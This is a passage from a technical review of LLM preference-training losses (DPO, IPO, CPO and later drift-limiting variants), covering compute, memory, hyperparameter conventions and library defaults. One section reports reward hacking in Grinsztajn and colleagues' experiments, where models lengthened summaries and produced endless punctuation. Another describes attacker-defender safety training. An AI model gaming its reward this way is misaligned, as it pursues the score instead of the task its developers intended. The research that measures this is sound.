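There is much less evidence on reasoning. *RainbowPO* covers only chat and leaves reasoning to future work. The nearest comparison comes from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems on which Meng and colleagues also tested their Mistral models. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4.

| Model | Start | DPO | IPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B with SFT | 1.3 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
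| Mistral 7B Instruct | 12.6 | 16.3 | 16.2 | 22.6 |

CPO ranked last of the three on the first model but first on the second, where it also beat SimPO's 21.0. These win rates do not correct for length, so CPO's longer answers may have raised its scores. Arena-Hard also measures which answer a judge prefers, not whether it is correct.

CPO's likelihood term could be more useful in mathematics than in chat, because it opposes likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues consider especially harmful in mathematics. Testing this would require training DPO, IPO and CPO on the same worked solutions and checking the final answers.

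## Memory, hyperparameters and implementation

CPO saves memory and computation because it never runs a reference model. Xu and colleagues say the saving is a factor of two. When all of a model's parameters are trained, the saving is closer to a tenth of the memory and a quarter of the computation, and developers using DPO or IPO can avoid much of the extra memory and computation.

### One training step

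For each pair in a batch, the policy processes the prompt followed by y_w and the prompt followed by y_l. The code sums the log-probabilities of each response's tokens to get log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x). In DPO and IPO, the reference model processes the same two texts, and the four log-probabilities give the margin h. CPO uses only the policy's two log-probabilities. Its likelihood term reuses log π(y_w|x), so that term requires no extra pass.

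A backward pass then computes the policy's gradient. It uses the intermediate results of the policy's forward pass, called activations, so these have to stay in memory until then. The reference model is frozen and has no backward pass, so its activations can be discarded immediately.

### Does CPO halve the cost?

Xu and colleagues argue that DPO doubles memory use because it stores two models, and doubles processing time because it runs them one after the other. Both claims leave out the parts of training that use the most memory and time.

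A common estimate is that a forward pass takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass about 4. Training the policy therefore takes about 6. DPO also runs a forward pass through the reference model, which brings its total to about 8, so CPO needs a quarter less computation. Many developers also use gradient checkpointing, which discards most activations and recomputes them during the backward pass. This raises the totals to about 8 for CPO and 10 for DPO, and reduces the saving to a fifth.

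Full training typically takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps. A model with 13 billion parameters, the size of ALMA-13B, therefore needs 208 GB. A frozen reference model of the same size needs only its weights, which take 26 GB.

Xu and colleagues froze ALMA's weights and trained only 12 million parameters in low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices added to those weights. Gradients and optimiser state then take less than 0.2 GB, so a second copy of the model would double the memory, but DPO doesn't need one when it trains adapters.

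### Avoiding the second model

When a model is trained with adapters, the policy and the reference share frozen weights. If the adapter was new when preference training began, switching it off recovers the reference. ALMA-13B-LoRA already had an adapter from SFT, so switching that adapter off would give the model from before SFT, not the reference.

The *DPO Trainer* documentation for version 0.9.4 of TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, describes two efficient solutions. A developer can merge the old adapter into the main weights and train a new one on top, though this is more complicated if the weights are compressed. Or the developer can load the old adapter twice, train one copy and switch to the other for the reference passes. For ALMA, the extra copy would take about 24 MB.

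The other option is to compute the reference model's log-probabilities before training. They are constant for a fixed dataset, so a developer can store two numbers per pair and unload the reference model. For ALMA's 22,000 pairs, these numbers take up less than 200 kB.

The table compares memory use for a 13-billion-parameter model. It leaves out activations, which depend on batch size and response length. Including them would make the percentage savings smaller.

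| Setup | CPO | DPO or IPO | CPO's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training, reference in memory | 208 GB | 234 GB | 11% |
| Full training, reference log-probabilities precomputed | 208 GB | 208 GB | almost none |
| Adapters, separate reference model | 26.2 GB | 52.2 GB | 50% |
| Adapters, starting adapter loaded twice | 26.2 GB | 26.2 GB | about 0.1% |

Computation is harder to save than memory. Swapping adapters still requires the reference passes, which make up a larger share of the work because the backward pass skips the gradients of the frozen weights. Without checkpointing, CPO then saves about a third of the computation by avoiding the reference passes. Precomputing the reference log-probabilities reduces computation only when training goes through the data more than once. Over three epochs with checkpointing, it reduces CPO's saving from 20% to 8%, but over a single epoch, as with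 ALMA, the saving stays the same.

Precomputing also requires a fixed dataset and a fixed reference. According to the current version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, TRL does not support precomputing for streamed datasets or with the option that periodically updates the reference.

### What the settings mean

DPO's β and IPO's τ act on the margin h, so they affect how far training moves the policy from the reference. CPO has two settings, β and the weight of the likelihood term. Neither involves the starting model, so drift under CPO depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps. The second setting also means tuning takes more compute, since trying five values of each setting takes 25 runs instead of five. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to recent DPO variants in general in *IRPO*.

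Researchers write the IPO loss in several ways, and the same number can mean different targets:

| Form of the loss | Target for h | Setting for a target of 5 | Slope at h = 0 for that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (h − 1/(2τ))² | 1/(2τ) | τ = 0.1 | −10 |
| (½ − βh)² | 1/(2β) | β = 0.1 | −0.1 |
| (βh − 1)² | 1/β | β = 0.2 | −0.4 |

The τ in the first form equals half the β in the last. The slopes differ because the forms multiply the loss by different constants. Adam largely cancels such a constant because it divides each update by the size of recent gradients. The constant still matters if the code clips large gradients or adds another loss term.

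TRL also uses the name β for IPO. The current documentation equates it with τ in the IPO paper, so β = 0.1 gives a target gap of 5. Version 0.9.4 described β as the reciprocal of the gap, which would give a target of 10 if read literally.

### Summing or averaging over tokens

The IPO loss uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over its tokens. Some implementations divide each sum by the number of tokens. If both responses have L tokens, the averaged margin is h/L, and the loss is smallest when

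h = L / (2τ)

With τ = 0.1 and 200-token responses, averaging over tokens raises the target for h from 5 to 1,000. A developer who switches from summing to averaging would have to raise τ to 20 to keep the target at 5. At τ = 0.1, the averaged target of 5 nats per token is so large that training may never reach it, in which case IPO's finite target does little to limit drift.

TRL made this switch, and *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024) traces the averaging to a specific change in its code. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* told readers who wanted to use IPO to install TRL's development version because of a "discrepancy", which was probably the same issue.

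Version 0.9.4 of the documentation attributes the averaging to the IPO paper, but this is doubtful. The published loss uses whole-response probabilities, and Grinsztajn and colleagues, including Azar, note that the paper tested only bandits and did not discuss averaging.

The switch affects comparisons between methods. Hugging Face's *Comparing DPO with IPO and KTO*, for example, is a collection of chat models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, IPO and KTO, another preference method. Changing how the code treats tokens changes IPO's target by a factor of the response length but leaves DPO unchanged. An IPO score from TRL is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

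To test the effect directly, Grinsztajn and colleagues used summed and averaged versions of DPO and IPO to train Llama 2 7B to summarise Reddit posts, trying five values of β for each. A reward model ranked the training pairs and scored the results.

| Method | Best β, summed | Best β, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 3 |
| IPO | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The best β was 30 times as large with averaging, mostly because the target is then measured per token instead of per summary. Their IPO uses the second form in the table of losses, so without averaging, β = 0.01 gives a target of 50 nats for the whole summary. With averaging, β = 0.3 gives 1.67 nats per token, or about 75 nats for a summary of 45 tokens, a typical length in these experiments.

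At their best settings, the averaged versions improved more slowly than the summed ones and reached a higher peak reward, then settled at about the same level. During the first one and a half epochs, they had higher rewards for summaries of a given length. By the end of the second epoch, their summaries had become longer, and some ended in endless punctuation. The summed versions also showed this reward hacking, but to a lesser extent.

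The theory behind averaging suggests why long responses can become a problem. Grinsztajn and colleagues derive it from a modified objective whose optimum satisfies

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = |y| × ( r(x, y)/β − log Z(x) )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. A response whose reward is above a threshold gains log-probability in proportion to its length, so the regularisation is weaker for longer responses. The earlier limit of 1/(2τ) nats on the drift of the exact IPO optimum no longer applies.

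Averaging also affects CPO's likelihood term. As Grinsztajn and colleagues point out, SFT code normally averages over tokens. If a CPO implementation does this for the likelihood term but sums in the preference term, a weight of 1 becomes an effective weight of 1/L. With β = 0.1 and m = 0, the likelihood term would push a response up 20 times as strongly as the preference term if both were summed. With the averaged likelihood term, that ratio falls to two thirds for a 30-token translation and one twentieth for a 400-token answer. The likelihood term would then give much less protection against falling likelihoods than the CPO formula implies.

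### Library support and defaults

TRL offers DPO and IPO through the same trainer, which defaults to DPO's logistic loss and a β of 0.1 for both methods. Users can also combine DPO with an SFT loss on the preferred responses. This is the "DPO plus likelihood term" that came close to CPO in translation.

The default learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ in version 0.9.4 and is now 10⁻⁶, fifty times lower. About 10⁻⁵ is suggested for adapters. The reduction fits Lambert's observation that DPO became popular only after developers found that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. Rerunning an old script with the new defaults may produce much less drift at the same β.

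Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer* describes CPO as a general approximation of DPO that also suits chat, although the theorem behind that description does not prove it. By version 1.4, the trainer was in TRL's experimental section.

Other libraries support these losses. EasyDeL has an IPO option, and Twinkle has a CPO loss whose example uses β = 0.1 and a likelihood weight of 1. According to its documentation, Swift uses a default β of 0.1 for DPO and adds an SFT loss with a default weight of 1. DPO training in Swift may therefore include a likelihood term that TRL's default does not.

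TRL now also includes a length-averaged DPO loss. BrownianNotion (2026) proposed it in *Add length-normalized sigmoid loss type to DPO trainer* because the Tulu 3 and OLMo developers had used it. Its β needs the same conversion as the β in averaged IPO.

### What to log during training

TRL's DPO trainer records the average log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses separately. It also logs "rewards", which are β times the log-ratio of policy to reference. Dividing a reward by β gives the log-ratio in nats, so a preferred reward of −2 at β = 0.1 means the average log-probability of preferred responses has fallen by 20 nats. Developers should plot both response types, because the margin can widen while both become less likely. Recording them on held-out pairs too helps distinguish general changes from memorisation.

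These figures describe responses in the dataset. To measure drift in what the model writes, developers need the sampling estimate of reverse KL described earlier. They can sample one response to each of a few hundred held-out prompts, without lowering the temperature or cutting off unlikely tokens. If the log-ratios of policy to starting model have a standard deviation of 20 nats, 400 samples give a standard error of 1 nat. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists this KL among the statistics logged by one of its reinforcement-learning trainers, but the DPO trainer's standard metrics do not include it. Precomputed reference log-probabilities cannot be used for this estimate because the sampled responses are new. CPO users also need to keep the starting checkpoint and load it for each measurement, which temporarily reduces the memory saving.

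The same samples show whether responses are getting longer. Length also helps to interpret the KL, which is summed over tokens, so a policy can have a higher KL per response because it changed more at each token or because its responses are longer. Counting the responses that reach the length limit and reading some of them can reveal problems that an average would not show, such as endless punctuation.

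Finally, testing the model on a fixed set of unrelated tasks before and during training can reveal forgetting. For a model trained on translation preferences, these tasks could include summarisation, arithmetic and translation between language pairs absent from the preference data.

### What the loss curves hide

In the over-optimisation experiments, summaries got worse while training continued to improve the objective. This contradicts an earlier edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which advised users to treat a rising reward margin as a sign of improvement.

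The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the margin, so neither loss curve shows which response's probability changed. The IPO curve also doesn't show whether margins are above or below the target. With a target of 5, margins of 3 and 7 both give a loss of 4, so developers should log the average margin and its spread alongside the loss.

In CPO, the likelihood term can dominate the loss curve. If both responses have a summed log-probability of −20, the likelihood term contributes 20 to the loss and the preference term only 0.69. A steady fall in the total may therefore hide a worsening preference term, which is a reason to plot the two terms separately. Separate curves still don't measure drift from the starting model. Developers could track the margin h under CPO too by storing the starting model's two log-probabilities for each pair before training, which would require one extra forward pass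 over the data.

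## Methods that add a direct limit on drift

None of the three losses contains KL(policy, reference), so later methods try to limit drift more directly. Online IPO trains on the policy's own responses, and one version of EXPO trains on the reference's, so both act on responses outside the preference data. C2-DPO, budgeted regularisation and χPO change the loss on the existing pairs, which takes less compute but leaves most of the policy's distribution unconstrained. Trust-region methods update the reference, and the trained policy usually ends up further from the original model.

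### Training on the policy's own responses

Offline IPO cannot react when the policy starts giving a response that the dataset lacks. Calandriello and colleagues address this with online IPO, which keeps the IPO loss but creates new pairs at every step:

1. Sample two responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Use a preference model, trained beforehand on labelled pairs, to estimate the probability p that the first response is better.
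3. Compute the IPO loss with each response as the winner, and weight the two results by p and 1 − p.
4. Update the policy, treating the two samples as fixed.

With the weights in the third step, the best margin for a pair is (2p − 1)/(2τ), so weak preferences get a smaller target than clear ones. Tang and colleagues show with a gradient argument that the sampling in the first step makes IPO's squared penalty push in the same direction as reverse KL.

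In the earlier example with three responses and τ = 1, a policy could meet the target for A and B while giving C a probability of 99%. Online IPO would also compare C with A. The margin of C over A is 5.8, but the target would be at most 0.5 even if every labeler preferred C, so training would lower the probability of C.

Online IPO also has a link to game theory. Suppose two policies compete, and each one's payoff is its probability of winning, minus τ times its own KL from the reference, plus τ times its opponent's KL. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Calandriello and colleagues prove that online IPO has its solution at this equilibrium, where both players use the same policy:

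π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( p(y beats π) / τ ) / Z

Here p(y beats π) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π. Offline IPO instead rewards a response for beating the responses in the dataset.

The equilibrium policy's reverse KL from the reference is at most 1/(2τ) nats. The policy beats itself half the time, so its win rate can be at most one half higher than the reference's. The exact optimum of offline IPO has this limit only if the reference produced the dataset's responses. A real run may stop before it reaches the equilibrium, and the preference model can still make mistakes on responses unlike its training data.

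IPO-MD samples responses from a mixture of the policy and the reference, with probabilities proportional to π(y)^(1−b) × π_ref(y)^b. With b = 0 this is online IPO, and a larger b keeps the sampled responses closer to the reference. Sampling whole responses from this mixture is infeasible, so Calandriello and colleagues mix the two models' next-token scores instead. In theory, the mixture is the Nash equilibrium of the same game with a stronger penalty, τ/(1 − b), and the trained policy is a best response to that mixture.

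One experiment compared online IPO, IPO-MD and online DPO on news summarisation, using a 770-million-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter preference model. PaLM 2 preferred online IPO's summaries to online DPO's in 60.8% of comparisons, and IPO-MD's to online DPO's in 60.0%. Online IPO and IPO-MD were statistically indistinguishable. Because all three methods sampled online, the result favours IPO's loss in that setting but does not measure the effect of online sampling. In the offline experiments, by contrast, DPO and IPO reached similar peak performance after tuning.

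*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* applies these ideas to safety training. An attacker model rewrites requests while a defender model learns to answer harmless ones and deflect harmful ones. The attacker succeeds when the defender confuses the two kinds of request. A judge model compares pairs of responses. The attacker and defender each have their own reference model and KL penalty.

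The paper derives an IPO-MD version of this training, but the algorithm in its main text uses the DPO loss and takes only the sampling idea from IPO-MD. It generates samples with a moving average of each model's past weights, and the paper reports that these off-policy samples made training significantly more stable. For Qwen2.5-7B, the method preserved or improved usefulness and made attacks less successful. Because this average gradually follows the policy, only the reference in the loss ties training to the original model.

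### Keeping probability on the compared responses

The DPO and IPO losses stay the same when the probabilities of both responses in a pair fall by the same factor. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for this by showing that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective than RLHF's, one whose KL sum covers only the responses in the dataset.

Suppose an unseen response has at least as high a reward as a dataset response y. At the optimum of the weaker objective, y then has at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. The argument has three steps:

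1. Adding a little probability to y changes the objective at a rate of r(y) − β × [ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + 1 ].
2. Adding it to an unseen response u changes the objective at a rate of r(u), because u has no penalty.
3. At the optimum, moving probability from y to u cannot help, so the first rate must be at least r(u). Since r(u) is at least r(y), log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) can be at most −1.

This matches the falling likelihoods seen in practice, but it does not prove what causes them. The DPO loss can also be derived from the full RLHF objective, which has no such effect.

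C2-DPO restricts how the two probabilities can move. Write s_w and s_l for the log-ratios of policy to reference on the preferred and dispreferred responses. The logarithmic version of the constraint is s_w + s_l = 0. Together with a margin of h, this gives s_w = h/2 and s_l = −h/2, so the preferred response must gain probability. Despite the method's name, training applies the constraint as a penalty:

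L_C2-DPO = L_DPO + λ × average of (s_w + s_l)²

In the earlier example, the reference gives both responses a log-probability of −20. A policy that gives them −17.5 and −22.5 has no penalty. A policy that gives them −40 and −45 has the same margin, but its s_w + s_l is −45. With λ = 0.0002, the value used in the experiments, the penalty is 0.41, nearly as large as the DPO loss of 0.47 at β = 0.1.

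Another version keeps the pair's total probability constant. In the three-response example, this constraint would select the policy that keeps C at 0.20. The effect is much weaker for long responses. If the pair's total probability is four billionths, the remaining 99.9999996% can still shift freely among other responses. Asadi and colleagues' constraints therefore limit likelihood displacement on the pairs but do not bound the KL.

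All four variants tested beat DPO in direct comparisons judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 200 held-out UltraFeedback prompts and averaging over 10 random seeds. The logarithmic version did best, and it also beat DPO when used to train a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model. The same penalty can be combined with IPO, though the main experiments used DPO.

### A budget for falling likelihood

CPO's likelihood term opposes any fall in the probability of preferred responses, including falls that accompany improvement. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, allow a limited fall instead. (This Chen did not lead the study of ranking accuracy.) They add the following term to DPO or IPO:

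λ × average of max( 0, log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π(y_w|x) ) − δ )

The number δ sets how far, in nats, the log-probability of a preferred response can fall below its reference value without a penalty. With δ = 4, the probability can fall to about 1/55 of its reference value. If the reference log-probability is −20, a fall to −22 adds nothing to the loss and a fall to −40 adds 16λ. CPO would penalise both falls, and would keep pushing the probability up even if it had never fallen.

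The budget also roughly limits forward KL. Rafailov and colleagues' approximation estimates forward KL from preferred responses, provided these resemble samples from the reference model. If every pair stays within budget, that estimate stays below δ. The limit is approximate because labelling selects some responses over others, and because the budget is a soft penalty, so pairs can exceed it.

Chen and colleagues tested the term on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used a larger Llama model to choose the preference pairs and Mixtral 8x7B to judge the answers. Unlike the original CPO loss, their CPO baseline divides log-probabilities by length and adds a target margin.

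| Model and benchmark | DPO | DPO with budget | IPO | IPO with budget | CPO, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | 73.1 | 74.4 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 79.7 |
| Llama, Arena-Hard | 80.5 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 79.5 | 83.4 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | 67.8 | 67.4 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 48.6 |
| Mistral, Arena-Hard | 71.8 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 71.2 | 71.1 |

The budget made little difference to peak quality, with small gains on one benchmark and small losses on others, but likelihood fell less. Adding a budget to SimPO on Llama changed the score from 85.3 to 85.9, and the average log-probability per token of preferred responses ended at −2.03 instead of −2.47.

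### χPO and a stronger divergence

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak. They add a χ² (chi-squared) penalty, which grows with the ratio z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) instead of its logarithm. This penalty is large when the policy gives a response much more often than the reference does, such as 100 times as often. Data sampled from the reference contain few examples of such a response, so its learned reward is unreliable.

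Their method, χPO, follows the DPO derivation with a different penalty:

1. Penalise the policy by β times the sum of its χ² divergence and its KL from the reference. This sum equals the reference's average of ½(z − 1)² + z log z.
2. Differentiate that expression with respect to z, which gives z + log z. At the optimum, the reward of each response is then β(z + log z) plus a constant for the prompt.
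3. Put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model. The constants cancel as in DPO.

The resulting loss is

L_χPO = − average of log σ( clip[ β(z_w + log z_w) − β(z_l + log z_l) ] )

The clip keeps the reward difference within a fixed range. The loss would be the same as DPO's without the clip and the two added z terms.

The change greatly reduces how much the optimal policy can raise a response's probability. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the probability can grow by a factor of up to about e¹⁰, or 22,000, under a KL penalty alone. Under χPO the factor is at most about 11, up to a constant. The table applies both penalties to the earlier example, where the reference gives response C a probability of 1% and C has a reward of 3.

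| β | Probability of C, KL penalty | Probability of C, χPO penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 5.3% |

χPO avoids most of the damage if C's reward is an error, but it improves much less at the same β if C really is the best response.

χPO's main advantage over DPO is a theoretical guarantee. Define a target policy's coverage coefficient as its average value of π_target/π_ref over its own responses. With n pairs and a suitable β, χPO's average reward falls short of the target's by an amount that grows with the square root of this coefficient divided by n. A policy that always gave C would have a coefficient of 100, so matching it could take about 100 times as many pairs as matching the reference. DPO's known guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy that training could produce, even when the target is well covered.

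Unlike the guarantee for RPO, this one doesn't require convexity, but it assumes that the reference model generated the responses, that preferences follow Bradley–Terry and that the model can represent the optimum. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on the target's coverage, which is unknown. For whole responses, z can be very large. A log-ratio of 10 nats makes z about 22,000, so with β = 0.1 the implicit reward is about 2,200, compared with 1 in DPO. How the method behaves in practice may then depend largely on the clip, which gives no gradient outside its range.

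### EXPO and an explicit penalty

*Explicit Preference Optimization* raises a different problem with DPO and IPO. It proves that, under mild conditions, if the reference is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, minimising a DPO-type loss cannot improve the policy on the poor prompts without making it worse on the good ones. Both losses depend on the policy only through the margin, which is zero on every prompt when the policy equals the reference. Fitting the labels usually requires a nonzero margin, so training moves the policy away from the reference even on prompts where the reference was ideal.

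The proposed alternative, EXPO, has two versions. The first minimises

L_EXPO = average over pairs of −log σ(m) + λ × average over reference responses of −log π(y|x)

The first term is CPO's preference term with β = 1, where m is the same difference in log-probability as in CPO. The second is a likelihood term on the reference model's responses instead of the preferred ones, so it measures forward KL from the reference model and covers unlabelled responses.

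The rows below show the difference in the two-response example, where 80% of raters prefer A. Under EXPO, the ideal probability of A is 0.8 because the policy's odds then match the raters'.

| Reference probability of A | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | EXPO, λ = 1 | EXPO, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9999998 | 0.988 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.1 | 0.99999 | 0.691 | 0.450 | 0.736 |

EXPO leaves the good reference unchanged at 0.8 because both terms of its loss are smallest there. Raising τ to 1 would lower IPO's result on the good prompt to 0.844, but its result on the poor prompt would then be only 0.130.

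How serious this objection is depends on what the policy is for. Moving from 0.8 to 0.988 is harmful if the policy should reproduce the spread of human preferences, but it is an improvement if the policy should give the preferred answer as often as possible. The theorem assumes an ideal policy that gives every response a nonzero probability, so it does not apply when the ideal is always to give the single best answer.

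The second version of EXPO uses a squared loss. For each pair, let q be the policy's probability of the preferred response divided by the sum of its probabilities for both responses, and let q_ref be the same share under the reference model. The loss is the average of ( q − [ λq_ref + (1 − λ) ] )², with λ between 0 and 1. A positive λ keeps the policy from becoming certain of the preferred response, even when raters agree unanimously. But q depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so this version constrains the probabilities of unseen responses no more than IPO does.

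In the paper's experiments, Pythia 2.8B was trained on dialogue preferences and film reviews. With GPT-4 as the judge, both versions of EXPO had higher win rates than DPO and IPO.

### Moving the reference or changing β

Another approach updates the reference model during training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces two versions, TR-DPO and TR-IPO, where TR stands for "trust region". The update can be soft, blending a fraction α of the policy's weights into the reference at every step, or hard, replacing the reference with the policy every k steps.

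Trust-region methods reset the reference model during training. The argument for doing so is that DPO's loss surface flattens as the margin grows, which makes it hard to reverse an early fall in the probability of preferred responses. Resetting the reference brings the margin back to zero and restores the curvature. In a toy test adapted from Rafailov and colleagues, repeated with 100 random seeds, DPO and IPO moved probability to unseen sequences, while the trust-region versions reduced the probability of those sequences.

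The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two versions of Llama 3 8B, with α = 0.8 and k = 32.

| Model | DPO | TR-DPO, soft | TR-DPO, hard | IPO | TR-IPO, soft | TR-IPO, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with SFT | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| Instruct model | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |

These gains are large, but the DPO and IPO scores come from the SimPO paper, whose experimental setup Gorbatovski and colleagues replicated. Results on Reddit summarisation were less consistent. At all three Pythia sizes, TR-IPO with soft updates lost more comparisons with ordinary IPO than it won. With hard updates, it won 52.5% of comparisons and lost 38.2% at 6.9 billion parameters.

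A moving reference does not limit drift from the original model. With IPO, the finite target then limits the margin gained in each period between hard updates, but not the total over the run. If the target margin is 5 and the model reaches it before each update, the margin measured from the original reference is 5 after the first period, 10 after the second and 15 after the third.

Measurements by Gorbatovski and colleagues are consistent with this reasoning. They trained Pythia 2.8B with each method, measured KL from the original SFT model, and had GPT-4 rate the answers. The methods performed similarly at low KL. As KL rose, the trust-region versions kept improving after the ordinary ones had started to decline, peaking at a higher KL. In these tests, moving the reference made drift less harmful but also increased it.

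ε-DPO, introduced in 2025, keeps the reference fixed and adapts β for each pair. It estimates how a slightly higher or lower β would change the policy's separation of the two responses. If the separation grows consistently in one direction, it adjusts that pair's β accordingly. This removes the need for one regularisation strength to suit every pair. But the adjustment depends on how clearly the policy separates the responses, not on its KL from the reference, so it does not impose a limit on drift.

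### Enforcing a stated limit

All of these methods use penalties, so the amount of drift still depends on the data. A primal–dual method instead starts from a stated limit and treats the penalty weight as something to learn. For IPO's win-rate objective with a limit of K nats, it would alternate between two updates:

1. **Primal update.** Improve the policy on win rate − τ × KL(policy, reference), with τ fixed.
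2. **Dual update.** Estimate the KL, then raise τ if the estimate is above K and lower it if below, without letting τ become negative.

The required τ can vary considerably with rater agreement. In the two-response example with a uniform reference, a limit of 0.3 nats requires τ = 0.27 when raters are unanimous and 0.16 when 80% agree. A primal–dual method would find these values without a separate search. Ziegler and colleagues adapted β in a similar way, but to keep the KL near a target rather than below a limit.

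How well a constraint limits drift depends on the quantity it limits. Limiting the average of h² on dataset pairs would take little compute but would not bound the KL. To limit reverse KL, a developer has to sample from the policy. Some constrained-training methods limit the expected harmfulness of responses, which does not necessarily keep the policy near the reference.

Sampling also makes the KL estimate uncertain. If the estimate has a standard error of 1 nat, a developer who wants 95% confidence that the KL is below 10 nats needs a measured value of about 8.4 or less. Repeated checks during training require a larger margin, because each check is another chance to underestimate the KL.

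### Sampling, models and tuning

The table compares what each method needs beyond the preference dataset.

| Method | Sampling during training | Models needed | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | two policy responses per prompt | policy, reference, preference model | τ |
| IPO-MD | two mixture responses per prompt | policy, reference, preference model | τ, b |
| C2-DPO | none | policy, reference | β, λ |
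| IPO with budget | none | policy, reference | τ, λ, δ |
| χPO | none | policy, reference | β, clipping range |
| EXPO, first version | none, if reference responses are sampled beforehand | policy | λ |
| TR-IPO | none | policy, updated reference | τ, and α or k |
| ε-DPO | none | policy, reference | β, ε |
| Primal–dual KL limit | policy responses for each KL estimate | policy, reference | K, step size for τ |

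Online IPO and IPO-MD need the most compute. In Calandriello and colleagues' experiments, the preference model was about four times the size of the policy. By the operation counts used earlier, scoring a pair with a model that size takes about as much compute as a whole offline DPO step, and generating the responses adds to that. IPO-MD also has to run the reference model for every token it generates.

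C2-DPO, the likelihood budget and χPO reuse the four log-probabilities that DPO and IPO already compute, so the main extra work is tuning. IPO with a budget, for example, has three settings to tune instead of one. Trust-region methods add little computation but rule out precomputing the reference's log-probabilities.

The first version of EXPO can unload the reference model from memory after sampling the responses. With one reference response per pair and responses of similar length, training takes about 12% more computation than DPO, plus the computation for sampling.

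Training offline and measuring the KL at a few checkpoints is a compromise that takes less compute. If the KL exceeds the chosen limit, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint or restart with a larger τ. This method needs no preference model, but it detects excessive drift only after the drift has happened.
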